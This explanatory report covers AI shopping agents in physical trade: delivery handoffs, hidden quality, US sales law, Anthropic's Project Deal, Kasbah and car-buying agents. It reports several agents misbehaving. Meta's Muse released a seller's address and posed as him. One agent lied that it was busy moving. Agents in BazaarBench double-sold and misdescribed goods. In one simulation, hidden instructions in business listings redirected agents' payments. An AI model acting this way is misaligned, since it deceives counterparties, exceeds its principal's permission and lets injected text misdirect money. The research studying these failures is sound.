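# AI agents in physical trade: how far they can carry a purchase through delivery, inspection and payment, and where people still take over

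## The steps of a physical sale, and what a handoff is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as sending offers or placing orders, without asking for approval of each step. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Technology companies, retailers and payment firms now offer agents that search for goods, bargain over them, order them and pay. An agent can complete the purchase of a cinema ticket or a software licence alone, but when the purchase is a sofa, a pallet of tiles or a second-hand bicycle, someone still has to collect, carry, inspect and accept it, and someone has to take responsibility if there is a problem with it.

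A handoff is a point at which a transaction passes from software to a person or machine in the physical world, or back. For example, a sale passes from software to a courier when the courier reads the pickup address off a phone, and passes back when the courier uploads a photo of the parcel on the doorstep. The upload gives the software only the information the photo shows.

### What agents could do online by late 2026

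Software could already haggle in 1996, when Chavez and Maes built Kasbah, a marketplace prototype that negotiated within price limits and deadlines its users set. In its trial with playing cards, people still swapped the cards by hand, according to AI Engineer's *Agentic Commerce*.

In 2026 such software reached ordinary shops and bank cards. In November OpenAI introduced a wallet that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). The wallet shows the seller, the items, the total and the card, and the customer still confirms the payment, for instance with a face scan (InternetUA, 2026, *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати*). Some retailers accept outside agents, while others, including Amazon, block them (Marketplace, 2026, *AI agents are here to help with your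 online shopping*).

Results so far are modest. Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each, and Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. About 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of $20 million for orders that agents placed through the payment processor Stripe from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. The figure covers only one processor, and Stripe's economist described the technology as three months old.

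Better software can probably fix most of those faults. A stronger model will ask about the gaming. The physical steps are a different problem, and an incident in September 2026 shows how suddenly a sale can reach them. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had let Meta's newly released agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, describes what happened when someone wanted to buy a keyboard. Muse confirmed that it was available, agreed a price and sent the buyer Robb's address. The buyer came with his wife and daughter, texted that he had arrived, and received the reply "yep I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about the sale or the visit. Nobody came out, and the buyer left after 20 minutes.

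When Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb maintained that he had entered the address as a pickup location and never agreed to its release. Either way, the search, the bargaining and the agreement all went through, but the sale failed at the door because no person who could carry out the handoff knew it was happening.

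### A bicycle, step by step

Suppose a man in Buffalo, New York, a private seller, lists a used cargo bicycle, the long kind with a box in front. A woman in Brooklyn, at the other end of the state, has an agent that finds the listing and negotiates a price of $1,200. A carrier collects the bicycle and drives it to her. She unpacks and inspects it, then keeps it or sends it back.

| Step | What someone must know | Who can know it | Already digital? |
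|---|---|---|---|
| Search | That such a bicycle is for sale, where, and at what price | Anyone who can read the listing | Yes |
| Bargaining | The least he will take and the most she will pay | Each side knows its own figure | Yes, once the principals have told their agents |
| Commitment | That both sides agreed to the same terms and had authority to do so | Both sides, from the messages | The terms, yes; the authority only if someone recorded it |
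| Collection | That the bicycle exists, that it is the one in the listing, and that the right person is taking it | The people at the seller's door | No, until one of them scans, photographs or signs something |
| Transport | Where the bicycle is, and whether anything has struck it | The carrier | Location usually; damage seldom |
| Inspection | Whether frame, brakes and wheels match the description | Someone who has the bicycle in front of them and understands bicycles | No |
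| Acceptance | Whether the buyer takes the bicycle as what she was promised | The buyer | Only if she records her decision |
| Payment | Whether the event that releases the money has happened | The bank knows about the money; the event depends on the steps above | The money, yes; the event, often not |
| Dispute | What state the bicycle was in each time it changed hands | Nobody for certain, unless someone made a record at the time | Only what people or machines recorded |

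Until collection, everything the agent needs is text and numbers that both sides produced in digital form. The serial number on the frame is also text, but someone has to turn the bicycle over to read it. From collection on, each digital record covers only part of the physical fact it stands for. A carrier's scan shows that a labelled box was in a certain depot at a certain hour, but not that the box contains a bicycle.

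The terms in online checkout systems reflect the same limit. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that OpenAI developed with Stripe for purchases inside ChatGPT, a "completed" checkout means that payment succeeded and an order exists. AI Engineer points out that this status doesn't show whether the goods arrived.

Weak evidence can trigger a payment. Suppose the buyer puts her $1,200 in escrow, where a third party holds it until someone confirms an agreed event. If that event is delivery, a scan at her door releases the money even if the frame is cracked. If it is a satisfactory inspection, release depends on the buyer's word, and she may have changed her mind. Escrow removes the risk that one side takes the money and vanishes, but it doesn't settle who observes the event or ensure that they report it honestly.

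### Four reasons for a person

A handoff may need a person for four separate reasons, which are easy to confuse because the same person is often needed for several of them at once.

The most obvious is a body, because somebody has to carry 30 kilograms of bicycle down the stairs in Buffalo. Somebody also needs the senses to inspect it by squeezing the brakes, spinning the wheels and running a thumb along the welds. Legal authority to sign is separate from both. The courier can sign on the carrier's behalf that he received a bicycle, but his signature cannot commit the buyer to keeping it, however closely he inspected it. A sale also needs someone who can be made to pay if it goes wrong. This can be a person, a company or an insurer, as long as they have assets that a court or a card network can reach.

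The courier at the seller's door carries the bicycle and has limited authority to sign for the buyer. He isn't qualified to judge the frame, and if he drops the bicycle, his employer is more likely than he is to pay compensation. A mechanic whom the buyer hires in Buffalo only inspects it. These distinctions matter because a different device replaces each function, so automating the carrying still leaves the other three needs unmet. A robot can carry the bicycle, and a camera may do some of the inspection. A mandate, a digitally signed record of what the buyer authorised her agent to buy or pay, can convey authority. Insurance, a deposit or escrow can provide money if someone breaks a promise.

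Of the four, the need for someone who can be made to pay depends least on how capable the software is. An AI agent has no money of its own for the buyer to claim. When an agent makes a bad purchase, the blame could fall on the developer of the model, the company that deployed it or the user who approved the purchase. There is no global consensus on which of them is responsible, according to LaMontagne in *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, an overview from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Whether an agent's promise binds its principal is another legal question, and it is especially pressing in car sales.

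### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

After riding the bicycle for three years, the seller knows more about it than the buyer can learn from six photographs. Economists have studied this imbalance since *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used second-hand cars to show that it can shrink or even close a market, as well as let sellers cheat individual buyers.

*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) gives a simple version of the argument that is easy to apply to bicycles. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound cargo bicycle is worth $1,400 to a buyer and $1,150 to its owner, while one with a hairline crack under the paint is worth $600 to a buyer and $400 to its owner. If buyers could tell the two apart, both kinds would sell, because each is worth more to the buyer than to the owner. But they can't, so both kinds sell for the same price.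 If half the bicycles on offer have cracks, the average one is worth $1,000 to a buyer, and no buyer who understands the odds will pay more than that. Owners of sound bicycles want at least $1,150, so they don't sell. Once buyers realize that only cracked bicycles remain, the price falls below $600.

With these figures, sound bicycles stay on the market only while fewer than about a third of all the bicycles are cracked. A buyer who pays $1,200 is betting, at odds of three to one or better, that hers is sound.

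Akerlof's own model uses a continuous range of quality and has a worse outcome. Quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at *x*, and each buyer values it at 1.5*x*. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This is true at every price up to 2, and the gap is wider above 2. No cars are sold, even though each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

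Used cars and bicycles do sell in practice. Akerlof chose his assumptions for clarity over realism, but his result explains why many of the institutions around trade exist. They keep bad goods from driving out good ones. A guarantee moves the risk of bad quality to the seller. A brand name lets a disappointed buyer retaliate by avoiding that brand next time. Merchants, in Akerlof's account, earn their living by telling good wares from bad and standing behind their judgement.

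Better bargaining doesn't solve this problem. The buyer's agent can ask forty questions, but every answer will come from the seller. If two skilled agents have only the listing to go on, they will reach the price of an average bicycle faster than two people would, and the owner of a sound one will still be tempted to keep it. For a sound bicycle to sell for more, somebody has to provide evidence from the bicycle itself or back a promise about it with money.

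Besides Akerlof's problem, which concerns what a thing is like before the deal, a sale can involve moral hazard, where people may be careless afterwards because someone else bears the loss. Moral hazard requires conflicting interests and actions that nobody can fully observe, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains. A seller whose money is already safe may wrap the bicycle in one layer of cardboard instead of three, and a driver who does not own the cargo may take corners fast. Observation can change how people act. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2000) studied American trucking as on-board computers spread, and found that drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with the computers. A record made during transport can therefore both settle an argument later and make one less likely.

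### Tender, inspection, acceptance and risk

Sales law has long covered goods sold at a distance, and it has a fixed name for each stage at which they change hands. In the United States, the rules are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted. New York's version would govern the sale of the bicycle.

The seller's side begins with tender. Section 2-503, in the New York State Senate's *Manner of Seller's Tender of Delivery* (2014), requires the seller to "put and hold conforming goods at the buyer's disposition" and to give the buyer whatever notice is reasonably necessary to take delivery. Under the drafters' official comment, which the Hawaii State Legislature prints with its own enactment, proper tender puts the other party in default if they fail to proceed. Toronto has its own sales law, but by New York's standard the keyboard sale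 never reached tender, because Muse gave notice when nobody was holding a keyboard at the buyer's disposition.

Under section 2-513, *Buyer's Right to Inspection of Goods* (2014), the buyer may then inspect the goods before payment or acceptance, at any reasonable place and time and in any reasonable manner. When the seller ships the goods, she may inspect them after they arrive. She bears the expense but can recover it if the goods do not conform and she rejects them. The parties can agree otherwise, and a buyer who agrees to pay cash on delivery has to pay before inspecting. According to the comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Buyer's right to inspection of goods*, paying first does not normally end the buyer's right to inspect after receipt. The comments also distinguish inspection, which checks performance of a contract already made, from examining goods at the time of contracting,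 which can affect the warranties. An agent that studies photographs before making an offer is therefore examining the goods, and the buyer's inspection begins later, when the box is open.

Section 2-601, *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery*, allows her to reject the bicycle if it fails "in any respect" to conform to the contract, subject to any limits on remedies that the parties agreed to. This standard is strict, but it applies only to what the contract requires, so her right to reject depends largely on the promises made in the listing and the agents' messages.

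A buyer accepts goods when she takes them as performance of the contract, and after that she can no longer reject them. Section 2-606, *What Constitutes Acceptance of Goods* (2014), gives three ways to accept. She can tell the seller, after a reasonable opportunity to inspect, that the bicycle conforms or that she will keep it even if it doesn't. She can let that opportunity pass without effectively rejecting the bicycle. Or she can act inconsistently with the seller's ownership, for example by repainting the frame. The official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *What constitutes acceptance of goods* treats payment after tender as one sign of acceptance, but never a conclusive one, so an agent does not accept the bicycle just by paying at checkout. Silence is the greater risk, because a buyer who leaves the box unopened for weeks, assuming her agent is dealing with it, may accept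 a cracked bicycle.

Under section 2-607, *Effect of Acceptance* (2014), once she has accepted the goods, she owes the price and can no longer reject them. She must also prove any breach and notify the seller within a reasonable time after she discovers it or should have. Section 2-608, *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part* (2014), gives her a limited right to revoke acceptance for a defect that substantially impairs the value of the goods to her and was difficult to discover before she accepted them. A crack under paint is close to a typical example, if she acts promptly once she finds it.

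Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys goods at a distance from a trader can also generally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of receiving them without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the return. This right does not cover purchases from private sellers, so it would not help the buyer of this bicycle.

Suppose the bicycle was sound in Buffalo but its fork was accidentally bent on the way to Brooklyn. Section 2-509, *Risk of Loss in the Absence of Breach* (2014), determines who bears the loss according to what the parties agreed about transport. If the contract only has the seller ship the bicycle, the risk passes to the buyer when the seller hands it to the carrier. If it requires him to deliver to her address, he bears the risk until the carrier tenders the bicycle there. If she had collected it in Buffalo, the risk would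 have passed on tender, because he is a private owner. With a dealer, it would have passed only when she received the bicycle. Her right to inspect does not delay the transfer of risk, so she can bear the risk before she has seen the bicycle.

All of these rules on risk assume that the seller kept his side of the contract. If the fork was already bent when the courier collected the bicycle, the seller is in breach and bears the loss. The buyer's $1,200 may then depend on whether the fork was bent that afternoon in Buffalo. The best evidence would be a condition report, a record of an item's state at a given time, made at the door before the van left.

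## Project Deal: AI agents bargain and colleagues swap the goods

*Project Deal* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a market among colleagues who shared an office. AI agents bargained on both sides of real sales, and the staff then handed over the goods. Colleagues in the same office can usually do without a condition report, which matters most when buyer and seller are strangers who live far apart.

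Anthropic had earlier let its Claude model run a small office shop. In December 2025 it recruited 69 employees in San Francisco for Project Deal, in which AI agents traded for them. Each participant had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions. For a week the agents traded in Slack, the messaging platform the company uses, where software gave them turns at random to post a listing, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in, and the agents agreed to prices without checking with the people they represented, even in bidding wars.

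Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and the same belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants learned which one only after answering a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings.

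### What a better model was worth

In the two mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. That is a big difference, since participants in the real market averaged between five and six deals.

Opus also got better prices. Forty-four items sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller each time. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking $60 and letting several interested parties bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

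A broader analysis compares prices for the same item across all 782 deals in the four markets. It estimates that having Opus earned a seller $2.68 more and saved a buyer $2.45, when the median price was $12. Anthropic warns that this may overstate the effect, since Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder. In the raw averages, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so part of it probably comes from differences in the goods sold.

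The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. These averages are not strong evidence, because deals that favoured the buyer and deals that favoured the seller can cancel out. But satisfaction with individual deals also hardly differed, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Outside an experiment the disadvantage would be even harder to spot, because a seller who gets $38 for a bicycle has no second market to show that it could have sold for $65.

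Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees in six offices traded books, reached a similar result by re-running each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. A research review in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) says earlier simulations had also found large differences between models, along with overspending and unreasonable deals.

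A person who delegates bargaining therefore depends on the agent's skill, which they can't easily judge. Losing a few dollars on a $12 item matters little, but the same disadvantage could cost far more on a car, where the other side is a business that bargains every day.

### The swap

After the survey, the participants brought in their belongings and exchanged them in person. Anthropic then gave each participant a gift card worth $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent. Anthropic was in effect the escrow agent for the entire market. It held all the money until the accounts closed, so no buyer could refuse to pay, and it had promised participants that the exchanges would really happen.

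Most of the other problems of physical trade didn't arise because the buyers and sellers worked in the same office. Nobody shipped anything, so no carrier could damage the goods, and nobody had to decide when the risk passed to the buyer. The goods were second-hand and could have had hidden defects, but a disappointed buyer knew where to find the seller, and sellers cared what their colleagues thought of them. One told Claude that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." Anthropic mentions no disputes, which is unsurprising given that the traders were colleagues and the prices were around $12.

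The buyers still relied on what the agents wrote. In one exchange over the bicycle, the buyer's agent argued for a lower price because of the state of the tyres and the latch, though neither agent could look at them. In another conversation, about a day out with an employee's dog, an agent apologised for a slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person online, and treats the episode as a warning against running such a system outside an experiment without more safeguards. The outing went ahead and no harm came of it. But if an agent falsely claims that a bicycle has new brake cables, a distant buyer may find out only when it arrives.

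The failure that did come to light at the swap was a duplicate purchase. One participant's agent had bought him exactly the same snowboard as the one he already owned. Nothing was wrong with the snowboard, so under the sales rules that would govern the cargo bicycle he would have had no right to reject it, and neither a photograph nor an expert inspection would have helped. The agent had worked out his taste very well from a short interview, but it had no information that he already owned that snowboard.

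He could have stopped the purchase in a few seconds if the agent had asked him. Anthropic says in a footnote that the no-approval design does not reflect how it thinks agents should work in the real world.

*Project Swap* measured how much such interviews miss. Participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. Anthropic considers this good for such a short conversation, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and only secondarily because of how they traded. Asking more questions or requesting approval would close much of that information gap without anyone having to handle the goods.

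### Kasbah's transaction centre

The 1996 prototype that Chavez and Maes describe in *Kasbah* also left the physical exchange to people. But it included a safeguard that Project Deal left out, which let users require their agent to get approval before closing a deal.

*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a simplified version that the MIT Media Lab tried with 171 symposium guests on 30 October 1996. Each guest received three objects and 50 units of play money, and could set up agents at kiosks to trade nine kinds of goods, including mugs, cameras and boxes of chocolates. In six hours the guests created 625 agents, 510 of which made deals. Owners learned by pager whom they had traded with and at what price.

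These agents used no AI. A selling agent began at the price its owner wanted and came down to the owner's minimum by a deadline, along one of three curves. Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, gives the formula for a later version:

P(t) = D − k(D − F), where k = ((t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀))^α

Here D is the desired price, F the final one, t₀ the start and t₁ the deadline. An "anxious" agent has α = 1, a moderate one 2 and a patient one 3. If a seller wants $100 and will take $60, then halfway to the deadline the anxious agent asks $80, the moderate one $90 and the patient one $95. A buying agent does the reverse. Owners could predict what such an agent would do, but they kept interfering. Chavez and colleagues counted an average of 6.5 changes or deletions per user in the 1996 trial.

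The organisers expected some people to miss the exchange, so they staffed a transaction centre and stocked it with spare goods and money. When both parties arrived, they made the swap themselves. When only one came, the centre completed the deal with that person. This worked because the goods were standard, such as Media Lab mugs, but a centre could not keep a spare of a particular used bicycle. Some guests also bought more than they could afford, because each agent had a price limit but there was no limit on the total an owner's agents could spend.

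In February 1998 the Media Lab opened Kasbah@MIT to the whole university, and members traded their own books and music for real money. It had no transaction centre. When two agents made a deal, each sent its owner the other party's email address, and the owners arranged to meet. Neither the system nor its administrators guaranteed anything. Sellers described the condition of their goods on a form whose default answer was "Used but not damaged", so a seller who skipped the question still listed the item as undamaged.

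Buyers and sellers could rate each other afterwards, for instance on whether the seller had described the item correctly or had tried to change the price at the meeting. A member with a terrible rating could open a new account. Smith thought the ratings were good enough for cheap goods, but warned of "devastating results" if people used them for valuable ones.

Kasbah@MIT attracted 719 members but very few sales. Smith blames a shortage of items that many people wanted, rather than the missing guarantee, and calls the numerical results inconclusive.

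### Simulated markets

Most newer research on agent markets leaves out the goods. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulation at Microsoft in which customers' agents ordered from Mexican restaurants or hired contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Agents could search, exchange messages, propose an order and pay. An order counted as a success if the business's record listed everything the customer wanted. The simulation involved no real food and did not include refunds, which were a possible later addition.

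The simulation does test how well agents choose, and the models of 2025 chose hastily. They picked the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but by their own figures it was only about 4.5 times when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose contractors. When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

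Some businesses in the simulation lied about themselves, for example by claiming a place in the Michelin guide, or hid instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Newer models may well resist such tricks better, and may compare more offers before they pay, but they still won't be able to tell from a description whether the kitchen is clean.

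*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the problem of second-hand goods. Its simulated market recorded who owned each item and what condition it was in, so the researchers could compare what agents promised with what they had. A hundred agents traded goods taken from eBay listings and were told to sell only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. The researchers then ran the market for a further simulated week, with each of five models running 20 of the agents.

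All five tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Of the deals their sellers committed to, 15.4% ended as completed sales even though the item was unavailable or worse than described. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Some buyers' agents confirmed shipments before the delivery date, which could release money from escrow before anything arrived.

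The most useful result is that inspection could remove almost all the gain from cheating if it caught every problem. Dishonest instructions raised an agent's average earnings from $20 to $33 a week, mostly through sales of things the seller never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated on the assumption that every buyer who inspected an item found the problem and refused it. Honest instructions now earned $17.65 a week and dishonest ones $18.18, so the gain fell from $13 to about 50 cents. Inspection would reduce the gain by less in practice, because inspectors miss problems and buyers sometimes accept flawed items. Even in the recalculation, 14 bad sales under the dishonest instructions went through, all of them shipments, which buyers in the simulation had no chance to inspect.

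### Real goods between strangers

No published experiment from 2026 appears to have repeated Project Deal with strangers and followed the goods until the buyer accepted them. *Project Swap* used real books, but the traders were again colleagues. *Hagglebee* (Lane, 2026) describes a classifieds board where AI agents post for-sale and wanted ads, but the ads are not evidence that anything has changed hands.

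The nearest large test has an agent on one side only. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a bargaining agent that thousands of individual sellers tried on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. In the researchers' evaluation, it reached a deal in 69.3% of conversations, against 55.3% for a plain language model. Another AI model judged whether the two sides had agreed, so the figures don't show how many buyers received what they expected. The agent picks its sales tactics at random from a set that includes offering free shipping, promising good after-sales service and warning that the item may soon sell out. When it offers free shipping, the seller has to pay the postage.

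With Meta's Muse, ordinary users began sending agents to deal with strangers, and the Toronto keyboard sale showed what can happen when a seller doesn't know that a buyer is coming. A buyer's agent can also cause trouble. The RealReal, a site for second-hand luxury goods, lets shoppers reserve an item for 20 minutes. In a test by The Verge, Muse kept renewing its reservations on ten items for hours without buying any of them, according to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours*. Many of the site's goods are one of a kind, so nobody else could buy them in the meantime. These reservations cost the agent's user nothing, whereas an agent in Project Deal that agreed to buy something had spent its principal's money, because Anthropic took the price off the gift card.

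## Buying a car through an AI agent

Few people haggle over anything more expensive than a car, except a home. The purchase also involves parties that had no role in Anthropic's office market, such as a lender, an insurer and a state title office, and each needs something from the buyer after the buyer and seller agree on a price.

### Twenty emails for a Golf R

Early in 2026 a buyer who blogs as nahtnam used Claude to shop for a Volkswagen Golf R, a fast hatchback. Claude drafted about 20 emails to dealers in California. The buyer sent them himself, checked rival offers by phone and went to the dealer to close the deal. He paid over $2,000 less than the list price.

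That is a good result for a Golf R. CarWhere's *2026 Volkswagen Golf R* (2026) lists 18 deals that buyers submitted, with an average discount of $377 and a maximum of $2,931. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that dealers seldom take $2,000 off. It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from Claude, because anyone patient enough to write to 20 dealers would probably have done well. Claude's main contribution was to reduce the work involved. The buyer sent every message himself, so Claude was closer to a drafting assistant than to an agent.

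Other buyers have delegated more. Mason describes how Aaron Stuyvenberg told an open-source agent, MoltBot, to research fair prices on Reddit, contact eight to ten dealers and use each dealer's quote to bargain with the others. The agent filled in the forms on the dealers' websites itself.

Email was enough for the Golf R largely because the car was new. New cars of the same model and trim are nearly identical and come with the manufacturer's warranty, so Akerlof's problem of hidden quality hardly arises. The dealers were therefore competing on price, which is easy to put in an email. Used Golf Rs would each have had their own history, so 20 quotes would have been for 20 different cars.

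CarEdge, a car-buying service, sells a packaged version of this approach. Its agent contacts dealers from an email address and phone number created for the purpose, so dealers can't pester the buyer. Smith (2025), in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*, reports that the agent had more than 2,000 paying customers within two months of its July 2025 launch, and that the company says it saves buyers an average of over $1,000 and about five hours. In one example, it negotiated the price of a Toyota RAV4 down from $37,356 to $35,600. But that saving is measured from the dealer's first quote, which a buyer haggling in person would usually have beaten too.

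CarEdge now offers the agent for $49.99 per car search and a human expert for $999. The expert's fee covers research, negotiation, paperwork and delivery, but the customer still signs the documents and picks up the keys.

### A sale between two agents

Chris Hudson, the general manager of Mark Miller Subaru in Salt Lake City, hired a CarEdge agent to shop at his own dealership and didn't tell his staff. According to CDG News, a trade publication for car dealers, they spent four hours on the deal, and neither of the two salespeople realised the customer was software. In Daily Dealer Live's *Hudson on Agent-to-Agent Sale, Perine on Titles, Simons on Used*, Hudson explains that the agent asked for the out-the-door price, which includes taxes and fees, and told each dealership what the other was offering. He could also set how aggressive the agent sounded, though Project Deal found little benefit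 in that.

Hudson then decided that the dealership needed its own agent. He published a free protocol called DMC-12, which sends enquiries from agents to a separate system so that they don't distort the dealership's customer statistics. He says he has since completed the first car sale with an agent on each side, and a few more.

The evidence for this is Hudson's word. He asked the head of CarEdge, who had never heard of such a sale, and he says no reader of his newsletter has corrected him in six months. One version of the story, published by CDG News (2026) on 22 May, describes an end-to-end sale between agents as still his goal. The version that reports the sale doesn't name the buyer, model or price, but mentions that a person may step in afterwards to answer questions about finance.

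Hudson also estimates that agent-to-agent deals make up about half a percent of car sales, which is very hard to reconcile with his own sale being the first. Half a percent of the roughly 16 million new cars Americans buy each year is 80,000. He may have meant deals in which an agent negotiates with a human salesperson, since he credits CarEdge with more than 100,000 such negotiations, but many of those must have ended without a sale. Yossi Levi, who founded the company behind CDG News, still treats agent-to-agent bargaining over cars as a prediction for 2029 in Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026).

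It is also unclear what the two agents had to bargain about, since Mark Miller Subaru has had a fixed-price policy since 2015, according to an August article in CDG News (2026). That policy removed haggling without AI. The article covers the dealership's latest project, an online route that lets customers skip the salesperson. The buyer chooses a car, sees its price at once and gets a firm offer for any trade-in within three business hours. The buyer then submits a credit application, a driver's licence and an insurance card, and accepts the final figures. An employee still brings the car and the paperwork to the buyer's home or office, explains how the car works and takes away the trade-in. The dealership processed about 40 transactions this way before the public launch.

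Standards for car-buying agents stop even earlier in the purchase. *Auto Agent Protocol*, by yankouskia, presents the protocol as a common language for such agents. It has five functions. Four return information about the dealer and its cars, and the fifth submits a sales lead, which somebody at the dealership has to follow up.

### After the price is agreed

Most of the remaining steps exist because a third party requires them or because the buyer would be foolish to skip them. The table describes a typical purchase from an American dealer.

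| Step | Who insists on it | What online dealers offer instead | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test drive | Only the buyer | A return period | Drives the car and decides |
| Independent inspection of a used car | Only the buyer | The dealer's own inspection, a warranty and a return period | Puts the car on a lift and looks |
| Trade-in appraisal | The dealer | A price based on the owner's answers and photographs | Checks the old car when collecting it |
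| Identity check | The dealer and the lender, partly because of laws against fraud and money laundering | An uploaded licence | Compares the licence with the buyer at handover |
| Credit check | The lender | An online application | Reviews unusual cases |
| Insurance | Nearly every state, and the lender | An uploaded insurance card | Very little |
| Signatures | State and federal law, and the lender | Electronic signatures where the state accepts them | The buyer signs |
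| Title and registration | State law | The dealer files the papers | Dealership and state staff process them |
| Collection | Nobody, but the car has to move | Home delivery | Drives or hauls the car, and hands over the keys |

No law requires a buyer to test-drive a car or hire a mechanic before buying it. Federal rules require dealers to post a notice on most used cars stating whether the car comes with a warranty and suggesting that buyers ask to have their own mechanic inspect it. An independent inspection usually costs between $100 and $300. The mechanic lifts the car, reads the fault codes stored in its computers, and looks for leaks, rust and signs of repaired crash damage.

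Skipping an inspection before purchase can also weaken the buyer's legal protection. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer who refuses to examine goods before the contract loses any implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. According to the official comment, this applies only when the seller has demanded an examination, and merely making the car available isn't enough. But a dealer could easily make that demand by email. If the buyer's agent replies that no inspection is necessary, it may have given up part of the buyer's protection without the buyer ever seeing the message. The buyer still has the right to inspect the car on delivery.

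Online dealers have replaced the test drive with a return period. Carvana, which sells used cars online and delivers them, allows seven days, and its larger competitor CarMax allows ten. A buyer can learn more in a week with a car than in a 20-minute test drive, and a careful one can take it to a mechanic. The inspection then happens after delivery, at the dealer's risk. A private seller with one car can't absorb returns the way a company with thousands can. US law has generally left return periods to the dealer, but since October 2026 California has given buyers three days to return most used cars that cost $50,000 or less. The European Union's 14-day right to withdraw also applies to cars.

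The lender's requirements are easier to move online, since they mostly involve documents. A lender wants to know who the borrower is, whether they can repay and whether the car is insured against damage. It also wants its claim on the car, called a lien, recorded on the title. A buyer who pays cash avoids the credit check but must still be identified if the payment is more than $10,000, because the dealer must report the payment and the payer to the federal government.

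The law requires signatures and a title transfer, so better software alone can't remove these steps. For most cars, federal law requires the seller to disclose the odometer reading in writing and the buyer to sign the disclosure. The state must then issue or update the title, the official record of who owns the car. Carvana replaced the showroom with a website but still had to handle each state's paperwork, and in 2022 Illinois suspended its dealer licence after complaints about late title transfers.

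Titles also cause trouble for trade-ins. On *Daily Dealer Live*, Lee Perine, whose company sells dealers access to state title records, described a paper title as a receipt for a past transaction, which can be out of date by the time a dealer sees it. If a title lists two owners joined by "and", both have to sign. Perine also described a fraud in which someone uses a forged document showing that a car loan is paid off to get another state to issue a genuine title with no lien, then trades in the car. Perine has a product to sell, but the problem is real, and software can help with it by querying the state's records. A query takes seconds, and an agent could learn more about ownership from it than a person would from the paper title.

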